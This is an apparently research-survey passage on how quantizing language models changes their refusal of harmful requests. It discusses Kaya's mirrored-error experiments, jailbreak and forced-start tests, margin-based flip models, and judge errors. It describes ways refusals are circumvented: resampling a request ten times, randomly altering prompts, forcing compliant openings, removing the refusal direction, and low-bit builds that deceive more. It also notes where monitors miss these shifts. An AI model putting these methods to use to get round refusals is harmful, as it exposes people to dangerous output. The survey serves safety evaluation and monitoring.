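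A host can prevent most of these losses without retraining the model. Howard and colleagues propose a method in which the engine first generates the start of a reply greedily. If that start matches a known refusal opening, the engine continues and returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise it discards the draft and samples a reply as usual. This preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals at temperature 2 and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. A monitor that tested the same model before and after a host adopted the method could record more refusals even though the weights had not changed.

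### One attempt and ten attempts

Users can send the same request again if the model refuses. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 3% of the time, the chance that ten independent tries produce no harmful answer is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so a user who tries ten times has about a 26% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An evaluator who switched from the single-sample rate to the any-of-ten rate would therefore record a jump from 3% to about 26%, even though the model had not changed.

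The any-of-ten rate for a whole test set depends on how compliance is spread over the prompts, so you can't calculate it from the single-sample rate alone. If a model complies 3% of the time with every prompt, its any-of-ten rate is 26%, but if it always complies with 3% of the prompts and never with the others, the rate is 3%. Moving from greedy decoding to sampling can shift a model from the second pattern toward the first, making it much easier to exploit while the single-sample rate stays flat.

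Real models fall between these patterns. In tests by Howard and colleagues at temperature 2, depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. If the 8.1% of lost refusals had been spread evenly over prompts and tries, the figure would have been about 57%. The slips therefore seem to cluster on certain prompts, although some of the 8.1% may be incoherent replies, which the ten-try figure excludes. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so not every slip was dangerous.

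Larsen's data show similar clustering. In 454 combinations of model and prompt, about 13% of the total, at least one of the 20 replies fully complied. For the median combination in that group, a user would expect to need only two tries to get full compliance, which means the model complies about half the time. A request with that compliance rate is borderline, rather than one the model firmly refuses with rare slips.

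Greedy decoding doesn't protect against persistent users either, because they can vary the prompt instead. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave greedily decoded models 25 randomly altered copies of each harmful request, some with only a few characters changed. This raised the success rate in three families of safety-trained models, by a maximum of 11 to 21 points depending on the family.

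### Safety behavior that refusal tests miss

A compressed model might keep refusing harmful requests while its behavior gets worse in other ways. An early version of *QuantiBias* (2026), released in July, made a strong claim of this kind. Quantized models still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers in multiple-choice tests, but volunteered stereotypes in about one in four open-ended answers. However, that share ranged only from about 24% to 27% across compression levels, so compression could explain only a small part of the stereotyping.

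Ferrara (2026) has since revised the paper and now reports little change in ordinary compressed builds. The main test gives Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B the opening of an article that states a stereotype and asks them to continue it. Ferrara counts rebuttals, meaning responses that challenge, correct or decline the stereotype. At 4.0 bits per weight and above, the share of rebuttals stayed within 5 points of the original model's. A second test checked whether any of five answers to a prompt endorsed a stereotype, using 320 prompts in eight languages. For Qwen builds at about 5 bits and above, the result differed from the original model's on 9% to 13% of prompts. Resampling the same model would produce about as many changes.

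At 2.8 bits and below, rebuttals fell by 25 to 54 points in all four builds that Ferrara tested, while refusal mostly held. Qwen at 2.8 bits still refused at least 98% of directly harmful requests, but about a quarter of its article continuations only repeated the opening. Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model trained from Qwen rather than rounded from it, refused just as reliably but endorsed the stereotype in 28% of its continuations, compared with 8% for the original Qwen. Gemma at 2.2 bits was the only rounded build that both kept writing and endorsed more stereotypes; the increase was 17 points according to one judge and 5 according to the other. It also refused 5.7 points fewer harmful requests.

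A build's name may not show which side of this divide it falls on. Ferrara's two "3-bit" builds actually stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight because the quantization tool kept some parts of the network at higher precision, and they behaved like the 4-bit builds. A monitor should therefore calculate bits per weight from the file rather than rely on its label.

Smaller models may develop problems at higher precision than larger ones. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on 12,148 multiple-choice questions about social groups. At 3 bits, the models gave stereotypical answers to between 6% and 21% of the items that had shown no bias before quantization. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that average scores can hide such changes because flips toward and away from bias often cancel out.

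*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports a counterexample, a 4-bit model that still followed ordinary instructions well but deceived more often on DeceptionBench and fulfilled more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Deception was the more sensitive measure, so a refusal test alone would have understated the damage.

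## The view that each build shifts refusal in its own direction

A third view holds that the effect of compression on refusal depends on the individual build. Each combination of quantization tool and group size introduces a different set of small errors into the weights. On this view, these errors determine whether a build refuses more or less than the original model, so neither the number of bits nor the name of the model predicts the direction. Two 4-bit copies of the same model might shift in opposite directions.

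A little arithmetic shows how this could happen. A neuron multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so rounding changes the neuron's output by the sum of each error times its input:

change in output = e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + e₃x₃ + e₄x₄

In the earlier four-weight example, 4-bit rounding produced errors of 0, −0.03, −0.02 and −0.04. If the inputs are 1, 10, 1 and 1, the output falls by 0.36. Swapping the first two errors reduces the fall to 0.09, although the errors are the same size. Reversing the signs of the original errors makes the output rise by 0.36. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) gives a more extreme case with equal inputs, where nine small errors of the same sign add up to a large change in the output, while larger errors cancel and leave it unchanged.

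These effects might cancel out over billions of weights. Refusal may also be fragile in some models, so that any disturbance of a given size shifts it in the same direction. The direction would then be a property of the model, and a monitor could measure it once per model. Kaya designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

### Two shifts with opposite signs

Kaya compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with builds of each on the same prompts, mainly using the default 4-bit format of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its computers. In the *forced start* test, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and had to continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, generated by a copy of the model without its refusal direction. In the *free start* test, the model received a jailbreak prompt and began the reply itself. Kaya used 200 prompts to explore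 the free start and kept another 400 for the actual test.

Kaya also wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they applied to. This makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards, although Kaya kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

When the start of the reply was forced, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of 562 prompts, compared with 18.0% for the original. The difference is 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 9.8. Only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful on 68 prompts, and only the original's was harmful on 33.

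With a free start, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of jailbreak requests, compared with 45.0% for the original, a shift of −10.3 percentage points with an interval from −14.0 to −6.2. The original complied on 54 prompts where the 4-bit build did not, and the reverse happened on 13. The 8-bit builds did not shift significantly in either test.

Kaya kept 400 prompts in reserve to check results from the 200 exploratory ones. Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original on the exploratory prompts but only 3.8 points more often on the reserved ones. The second difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

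Neither build shifted in the same way under all conditions. Llama's shift was zero with a forced start, and Qwen2.5's was −2.3 points with a free start, too small to distinguish from no change. When Kaya made Llama begin its replies to the same jailbreaks with "Sure, here is", most of its shift disappeared, so the shift seems to depend on how the model begins its replies. On SORRY-Bench, with no forced start, the shifts again had opposite signs, with compliance rising 3.2 points for Qwen2.5 and falling 5.0 points for Llama. The shift therefore depends on both the build and the test, and its sign could change if a monitor's prompts changed.

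### Fewer successful jailbreaks, but no better judgment

Quantization seems to have made Llama more likely to refuse requests written in the style of jailbreaks, whether or not they were harmful, so the increase in refusals doesn't necessarily mean the model became safer. Kaya sent 210 harmless requests in that style to both builds. The original refused 9.5% of them and the 4-bit build refused 15.2%. The refusal rate on the plainly worded safe questions in XSTest hardly changed.

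A standard measure from signal detection, d′, separates willingness to refuse from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Here z converts a percentage into its position on a normal curve:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests not fulfilled) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

This gives z(55.0%) − z(9.5%), or about 1.44, for the original and z(65.2%) − z(15.2%), or about 1.42, for the 4-bit build. The two values are nearly equal, as expected if the 4-bit build differed only in having a lower threshold for refusing. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of request had different grading rules and Kaya had not planned the test on harmless jailbreak-style requests.

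The two Qwen models changed in the opposite direction on harmless prompts. The 4-bit Qwen2.5's refusal rate fell by 6.4 percentage points on the XSTest questions, and the 4-bit Qwen3's fell by 8.6 points on the harmless jailbreak-style requests.

### Testing artificial rounding errors

To find out what determined the direction of the two shifts, Kaya built models with artificial errors. Write W for the original weights and E for the rounding error, the amount by which 4-bit rounding changes each weight. Kaya then made these copies, all stored at 16 bits:

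- **W + E** adds the real error back to the original weights. It should behave like the 4-bit build, and it checks that the method works.
- **W − E**, the mirror, reverses the sign of every error.
- **Shuffled** copies keep the same error values but move them to other weights in the same group of 64.
- **Gaussian** copies replace the errors with random noise of the same overall size.
- **W + aE** scales the real error, with a set to ½ or 2.

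The table gives the change in the rate of harmful or fulfilled replies, in percentage points.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| W − E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three copies) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three copies) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| W + ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
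| W + 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Refusal changed by an average of +0.4 points in the random copies of Qwen and −1.1 in those of Llama, because it rose in some copies and fell in others. In both models, the mirror's estimated change had the opposite sign from the real build's. Neither mirror result is quite significant alone, but each differs clearly from the real build's. If these models reacted in the same way to any disturbance of this size, the random copies and the mirror should have moved like the real builds.

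The mirror also allows a split of each shift into a part that reverses with the error and a part that doesn't:

reversing part = (shift for W + E − shift for W − E) ÷ 2
constant part = (shift for W + E + shift for W − E) ÷ 2

With the real builds as W + E, the reversing part of the shift is +4.6 points for Qwen and −7.0 for Llama, and the constant part is +1.6 for Qwen and −3.3 for Llama. Most of each shift therefore depends on the specific error, but up to a third of Llama's might appear under any error of this size.

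The shift also changed almost linearly as Kaya scaled the error from its mirror to double its size, by 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen and −7.2 in Llama. This makes it unlikely that the original results were flukes caused by a few unstable prompts. It doesn't show that rounding errors behave differently from random ones, though, because Kaya didn't scale any of the random errors, and those might also give straight lines with their own slopes.

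Six random copies per model is a small sample. For Llama, their shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build lies only about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, compared with about 2.8 for Qwen. Kaya's intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random errors, so Llama's real error could be a fairly extreme draw from the same wide range as the random ones. That reading still supports the view that each build has its own direction, but it leaves open whether rounding shifts refusal more than noise of the same size does.

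All three shuffled Llama copies refused more than the original, by 4.8 points on average, or nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian copies refused slightly less. The mix of error sizes within each group may also matter, not just which weight receives which error, but three copies are too few to tell.

### The same test on another trait

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, ran similar controls on a harmless trait. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences from a model instructed to love pandas. The sequences contained no reference to pandas, yet these copies named the panda as their favorite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for copies trained on neutral sequences. Researchers call this transfer of a trait through unrelated data *subliminal learning*.

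Masud and Shefa then quantized the copies to 4 bits with two methods, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differed in size by at most 4%. HQQ raised the panda rate to about 64%, and NF4 lowered it to about 29%. Shuffling HQQ's errors within groups of 64 changed the gap between trained and neutral copies to anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times its 16-bit value. As in Kaya's experiment, errors of similar size had very different effects.

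However, the same study gives a reason to doubt that refusal behaves this way. When the copies learned their preference from text that openly praised pandas, both 4-bit methods left the rate between 50% and 53%. The range of effects was about a fifth as wide as for the subliminal copies. Developers teach refusal openly, with examples of requests and refusals, so on this evidence it should be fairly stable. Kaya's jailbreaks may be an exception because the original Llama complied with 45% of them, and borderline refusals are easier to overturn than firm ones.

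For general ability, the size of the error may matter more than its pattern. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) compared real and artificial errors of equal size and found results that varied with the model family. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studied methods that mix the activations to remove extreme values before rounding them. Random noise of matched size reproduced 81% to 121% of the damage on a test of continuing a repeated pattern, but only 59% on a retrieval test for Llama-3.2-3B. If ability depends on the size of the error and refusal depends on its pattern, a buyer can use an ability benchmark to judge how badly a build is damaged but not which way its refusals have moved.

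### Builds with the same number of bits

Artificial errors only matter to a monitor if real builds differ in the same way. Kaya tried other 4-bit formats on the two models that had shifted:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLX default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
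| llama.cpp Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Among builds with exactly 4.50 bits per weight, Llama's refusal shift ranged from −10.3 to +1.0 points. Q4_K_M didn't shift refusal significantly in either model. Its extra half bit per weight doesn't explain this, because an MLX build of Qwen with 5.00 bits per weight still shifted by +4.1 points.

The table supports this view less well than it first appears to. Kaya measured how similar the errors of different formats were, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. MXFP4's error in Llama scored only 0.07 against the default format's, yet it moved refusal in the same direction and by more. No significant result in the table has the opposite sign to the default build's. The real builds clearly show that the size of the shift varies between formats, but the evidence that its direction varies comes mostly from the artificial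 errors.

*Jagged Robustness* reports one of the few examples of two builds of the same model shifting refusal in opposite directions. The original Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of 300 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, while a plain 4-bit build fulfilled 19.0% and an AWQ build 11.0%. These builds differ from the original by only 13 and 11 prompts respectively, which could be chance. The two 4-bit builds differ from each other by 24 prompts, which is less likely to be chance.

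*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of methods. The later version covers 66 quantized variants of four models, and no method was consistently the safest. An earlier version gives detailed results for two models on 1,067 English questions, chosen because a model was likely to decline them. A larger language model judged the replies and agreed with human raters 92% of the time. Before quantization, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 93.1% of the questions and Mistral-7B to 84.8%. The table shows the change for each build in percentage points.

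| Method and bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | +0.2 | −8.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | −8.6 | −5.3 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | −4.0 | −6.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | −8.8 | −14.7 |

QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The 2-bit AQLM build of Llama lost less than half as much safety as the 4-bit QUIP# build. In these results, neither bit width nor a method's ranking on another model reliably predicted which build would be safer.

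Nine of the ten builds became less safe and the tenth barely changed, which fits the view that compression weakens refusal better than the view that each build shifts refusal in its own direction. The 2-bit builds may just be damaged, though. Five linguists who read replies from the 2-bit QUIP# build of Llama found gibberish or repetition in 6.3% of them, compared with 0.7% for the original. Of the six 4-bit builds, five became less safe, but at least five losses in six would happen about 11% of the time even if gains and losses were equally likely.

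### Measures that fail to predict the shift

Testing every build takes a lot of work, so a quicker warning sign would be useful. The usual one is perplexity, or the closely related likelihood that a build assigns to ordinary text. Kaya measured how much likelihood each build lost on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. MXFP4 lost the most in all three models but did not change Qwen2.5's forced-start behavior. Llama lost the least of the three at 4 bits but had the largest shift. The clearest problem for such checks is the copy of Llama with half the rounding error. Its perplexity rose by only about half a percent, but its jailbreak compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

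The same gap appears when an engine rounds the attention cache instead of the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Multiple-choice safety tests may also fail to detect lost refusals. In the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, and so did a copy with its refusal direction removed. The copy's rate of safe replies to open questions was 30 points lower.

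Another approach is to examine the refusal direction inside the model. The direction itself could rotate, or the model's activations could fall at a different point along it.

Ordinary quantization barely changes the refusal direction. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, located the direction in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after compression. Its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ builds, compared with 0.34 to 0.90 for pruned models. They suggest this is why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones. However, their attack tests covered only the pruned models, where similarity predicted the damage poorly. When Llama-2 was pruned with safety data, the similarity was 0.35, and attacks that added a disruptive string to the prompt succeeded 13% of the time.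 When it was pruned with ordinary data, the similarity was higher, at 0.54, but the attacks succeeded more often, at 24%. Kadadekar's quantized builds also lost many refusals, even though the direction was nearly intact.

Kaya therefore looked at where activations land along the direction. At the start of the reply, the real error moved them the expected way in both models, toward compliance in Qwen and toward refusal in Llama, and the mirror moved them the other way. But activations also moved toward compliance in two Qwen builds that didn't comply significantly more often. One Gaussian copy moved them by 0.66 and MXFP4 by 0.61, compared with 0.80 for the default build. Llama's doubled error produced the largest rise in refusal but moved the activations toward compliance. The correlation between movement and behavior wasn't significant over 15 Qwen copies and was barely significant over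 14 Llama copies. One possible reason is that a single direction leaves out part of what produces refusals, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues.

Larger quantization errors may be easier to interpret. With a 3-bit attention cache, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports 8.2 times as much error along the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, and links this to Qwen's loss of refusals. But Qwen's total error was also about 4.5 times as large, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of the error's direction from the effect of its size.

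A broader internal measure also failed to predict how refusal would change at 4 bits. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) examine a model's internal state before it writes anything and read out the words that state could lead it to produce. Their safety margin scores how well words about danger separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, minus a penalty if words about complying appear more often on the harmful prompts. At 4 bits, the margin shrank in all three sizes of Qwen3 they tested, while measured refusal of harmful prompts rose by 2 to 3.5 points. Those rises amount to between 6 and 11 prompts out of 313 and may be noise, but the smaller margin would have suggested a fall. Polite refusals also contain many compliance words, as Prosvirnin and colleagues acknowledge, so the margin can shrink when a model merely refuses more politely.

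### Explaining the disagreement between the other two views

If each build shifts refusal in its own direction, we should expect studies of different builds to conflict. Kadadekar found large refusal losses, while Prasad and Pal, who tested different builds, mostly did not. Both could be right about the files they tested but wrong to generalize to "4-bit quantization". Kaya found a refusal loss in one test and a gain in the other within a single study.

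That explanation accounts for modest shifts better than large ones. No random error in Kaya's experiment shifted a model by more than 7.3 points, and the real 4-bit builds shifted by at most 16. Kadadekar's largest losses, of more than 50 points, far exceed that range, so the smaller models or the possible change of serving software in that study may have contributed.

The view also predicts that gains should be about as common as losses across many builds that aren't badly damaged. The results so far lean toward losses. In the Korean tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the share of safe replies in all three models. But fewer safe replies didn't always mean more harmful ones. Llama's AWQ build also gave fewer unsafe replies, 22% compared with 26%, because more of its output was invalid. A plausible compromise is that every error has a part that differs from build to build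 and a smaller part that all builds of a model share, like the constant part of Llama's shift. Averaging over many builds would remove only the part that differs.

Kaya's evidence is too narrow to settle how large each part is. It comes from three small models, with greedy decoding and replies cut off at 128 tokens, and the controls cover only two combinations of model and test. Kaya was the only human annotator and labeled only forced-start replies. On those replies, the human labels showed a much larger shift in Qwen than the judge did (+19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4). Only automatic judges measured Llama's shift, although a second judge also found a drop (7.2 points).

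If thousands of users each ran a different build, the build-specific shifts would mostly cancel in a population monitor's average. In practice, many people download the same popular file or accept the same default settings. If 30% of a population switched to a build like Kaya's 4-bit Llama, average compliance with jailbreaks would fall by about 3 points, and adding more users of that file would not cancel the drop.

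## When does a changed answer mean changed behavior?

The three views disagree first about how to interpret a changed label. If a model refused a prompt and its 4-bit build complies, compression may have weakened the refusal. But the prompt may also have been so close to the boundary between refusal and compliance that almost any disturbance would have changed the answer. Kaya used 8-bit builds as a null comparison to measure how often labels change for this second reason.

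With greedy decoding, the software added no variation of its own. Kaya regenerated 100 forced-start replies each from the original weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and every reply was identical to its first version. The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text about as well as the original models, but most of their replies were worded differently from the original models' replies, and the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of the 562 prompts. In the table, a positive shift means more harmful replies.

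| Model | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift (points) | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts differs significantly from zero. At 4 bits, 104 of Llama's labels changed, 52 in each direction, so its rate of harmful labels stayed the same. For Qwen2.5, 101 labels changed, 68 of them toward harm, and the rate rose by 6 points. A monitor therefore can't determine whether refusal got weaker from a finding that "18% of safety labels changed after quantization".

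Large tests of other abilities show the same thing. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) studied a model with 27 billion weights that picks one answer from a fixed list. Its Q4_K_M build gave only six fewer right answers than the original on 31,275 questions, but 436 answers got worse and nearly as many got better.

Churn affects how precisely a tester can measure a shift. For small shifts, the standard error is roughly √(churn / number of prompts). With 18% churn, that is 1.8 points for 562 prompts and 3.5 points for 150. Kaya saw this effect when checking the copy of Qwen2.5 made by adding the rounding error back to the original weights. On the first 150 prompts, this copy shifted by +0.7 points and the real 4-bit build by +4.7. Their rough agreement became clear only on the full set.

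### Distance from the boundary

A simple model explains how many labels can change while the rate stays put. Give each prompt a margin m, its distance from the boundary between refusing and complying, with positive values for refusal. In the earlier example, where "Sorry" had a 60% chance of opening the reply and "Sure" had 30%, the margin could be the logarithm of their ratio, ln(60 ÷ 30), or about 0.69. Rounding adds an error to every margin. If the errors average zero and follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, then:

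chance of a flip = Φ(−|m| ÷ σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A prompt exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance of flipping. The chance is 16% at a distance of one σ, 2.3% at two and 0.1% at three. If σ were 0.69, the "Sorry" prompt would have a 16% chance of flipping, and halving σ would cut that to 2.3%.

Expected churn is the average of this chance over all the prompts, so it depends on the prompts as well as the build. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a small model that picks from listed options, and counted the picks that changed. The same 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of picks on questions like those in Laya's training data and 21.4% on public benchmark questions. Only 4% of the training-like questions had a margin below one, compared with 59% of the benchmark questions. Replacing a monitor's easy prompt set with a harder one could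 likewise make churn jump, even if the builds stayed the same.

When the margin between a model's top two choices crosses zero, the model switches to the runner-up. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this pattern in AI agents that sometimes call tools that don't exist. Quantization mostly increased the frequency of mistakes that the original model already made occasionally, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. If refusal works the same way, quantization will mostly weaken it on requests that the original model already refused inconsistently.

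### Where the formula works

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested the formula on reward models, which score replies so that a developer can pick the better of two. The margin is the difference between the two scores. The researchers quantized the models to 4 bits by several methods and compared their choices on 2,985 pairs of replies. One quantized model changed its choice on 119 pairs, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so its accuracy hardly changed.

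The formula correctly predicted which choices would flip. In all 30 combinations of model and method, at least 89% of the flips lay within two σ of the boundary. But it overestimated the flip rate in every combination, typically by 20% to 45%. For the smallest model under plain rounding, for example, it predicted a flip rate of 15.7% on a held-out half of the pairs, and the actual rate was 12.5%. Counting flips on 200 sample problems gave a better forecast for the rest, with an average error of about 1.0 point compared with 2.4 for the formula.

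The formula predicted too few flips for some language-model judges that name the better of two replies. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did. Many flips happened at three to five σ, where a normal distribution would produce almost none. A chat model deciding whether to refuse is probably more like these judges than like a reward model, so the formula may understate how often fairly firm refusals flip.

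Refusal tests are more complicated because a reply involves many choices instead of one. *Chinese Decision* (2026) tested models that answer in a single step and found that 8-bit rounding changed only about 1% of 307,900 decisions. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed 3% to 10% of labels. Two likely reasons for the higher rate are that a changed token near the start of a reply can alter everything after it, and that the forced start puts many replies close to the boundary.

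The effect of bit width also seems to differ between single-step decisions and labeled replies. Under the formula, churn from small errors grows roughly in proportion to σ, and 4-bit rounding errors are about sixteen times as large as 8-bit ones. Blagojevich and Sunderland's Q4_K_M builds changed three to seven times as many single-step decisions as their 8-bit builds, while Kaya's 4-bit builds changed only two to three times as many labels as 8-bit builds. The size of the initial error may matter less once a reply has diverged.

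### Shrinking margins and pushed margins

In August 2026, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed a rival account in which quantization systematically pulls margins toward zero. Khan and Tiwari give its formula as m′ ≈ c·m + b, where m and m′ are the margins before and after quantization and c is usually below one. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, the account predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point.

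The two accounts fit into one equation:

m′ = c·m + b + noise

Multiplying by c alone can't flip a label, because half of a positive number is still positive, but it makes labels easier for the other two terms to flip. Noise flips labels in both directions for prompts near the boundary. A nonzero b shifts every prompt the same way, so it moves the refusal rate in one direction.

The three views differ on what b should be. If compression weakens refusal, b should point toward compliance in most builds. If ordinary compression changes little, b should be close to zero. If each build shifts in its own direction, the sign of b should vary between builds. Whether margins also shrink matters more for churn than for this dispute.

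The evidence on shrinkage is mixed. Khan and Tiwari tested it on Laya and found little shrinkage, with c between 0.95 and 1.01. Instead, margins fell by a roughly constant amount at each bit width, from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. They measured each margin in favor of the option the original model had chosen, so this drop is a general loss of confidence and doesn't favor any particular answer.

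Language models don't seem to show the same constant drop. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), compression lowered the gap between two nearly tied tokens about as often as it raised it. Across 372 compressed or perturbed copies, the median share of decreases was 50.4%. This is only weak evidence against Wu's account, because proportional shrinkage barely changes a gap that is already tiny.

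Two other results do show shrinkage. *HiFA4* (2026) found that a simple 4-bit version of the attention computation narrowed the gap between the top two options even on questions the model still answered correctly. Shewale and colleagues found that plain 4-bit rounding shrank the margins of their smallest reward model by about two-fifths. But adding c and b to their noise model improved its predictions of held-out flips in only 17 of 30 cases. Shrinkage may also help explain why their noise formula predicted too many flips. They estimated σ from all changes in the margins, including any shrinkage, which can't flip a choice by itself.

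### How noise can look like weaker refusal

Random flips can move the refusal rate even if nothing favors compliance. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and some disturbance flips 5% of the labels in each group. Then 45 refusals turn into compliance and 5 compliant answers turn into refusals. Compliance rises from 100 prompts to 140, or by 4 points. A significance test won't catch the mistake, because 45 against 5 is nowhere near an even split. In general:

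apparent shift toward compliance = flip rate × (share refused − share fulfilled)

Models with safety training refuse most plainly harmful requests, so flips of this kind would nearly always look like weaker refusal. Someone monitoring the builds could see refusal apparently weaken in one after another and conclude that compression erodes safety training.

Whether this happens depends on which prompts flip. If only prompts near the boundary flip, the hundreds of firm refusals don't matter, and flips in the two directions roughly balance as long as similar numbers of prompts lie just on either side of the boundary. This can be checked against Kaya's 8-bit results. The third column below applies the equation to the measured churn, assuming every prompt is equally likely to flip.

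| Model | Harmful replies from the original | Expected 8-bit shift (points) | Measured 8-bit shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.0% | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | +3.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | +2.4 | −1.2 |

The expected shifts did not appear, so the flips must have come mostly from near the boundary. The 8-bit builds are a mild test, since they flip fewer labels than 4-bit builds. Kaya's random perturbations are a better match because they were as large as the 4-bit errors, and they also moved the rate by only +0.4 and −1.1 points on average. Qwen2.5's 4-bit shift of +6.2 points therefore isn't just an effect of starting with many refusals. Llama's fall in compliance with jailbreaks isn't just an effect of its starting rate either, because equal flip rates push a rate toward 50%, and this one started below 50% and fell further.

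Reward models show the effect more weakly. Plain 4-bit rounding of the smallest model turned 258 right choices wrong and 110 wrong choices right, lowering accuracy by 5 points, even though only 10% of the originally right choices flipped, compared with 30% of the wrong ones. Shewale and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that 68% to 84% of the choices near the boundary, across their models, had been right, so more right choices than wrong ones were at risk of flipping. Refusal could behave this way on some prompt sets, and a null comparison on the same prompts would test whether it does.

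### Groups that move under a steady total

Behavior can also change while the total score stays steady. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized copies on 13 datasets about social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even when the total bias score did not change significantly. When the total did change significantly, bias was about as likely to fall as to rise.

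Most of this fits the margin model. Uncertain answers flipped 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones, and 4-bit copies changed 4 to 6 times as much as 8-bit ones. Hua and colleagues also trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, and flips became more common. That is better evidence that uncertainty causes flips than a correlation alone.

But some of the flips may not have been random. Within a single model, bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. If such differences persist on new prompts, the model's behavior has changed even though its overall score hasn't. Refusal could change in the same way, with fewer refusals on one topic or in one language offset by more elsewhere. However, comparing many groups across 50 copies will produce some large swings by chance, so the most extreme figures call for caution.

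The 21% figure also depends on a judge model, Llama Guard 3, which labeled a set of open-ended conversations as safe or unsafe. On two other open-ended datasets, many of the replies it flagged as harmful were harmless. On two multiple-choice datasets, which needed no judge, the figure was 13% to 14%.

### Errors by the judge

Kaya collected three sets of labels for the forced-start replies: the main judge's, Llama Guard's, and Kaya's own, made without knowing which build had written which reply. They give these shifts for the 4-bit builds, in percentage points:

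| Source of labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya's own labels | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama Guard | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Main judge | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

All three point to a shift toward harm in Qwen2.5 and to no significant shift in the other models. They disagree a lot about its size. One reason is that the main judge missed many harmful replies. If a judge makes the same errors on both builds, it shrinks the shift but can't create one:

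measured shift = (share of harmful replies caught − share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × true shift

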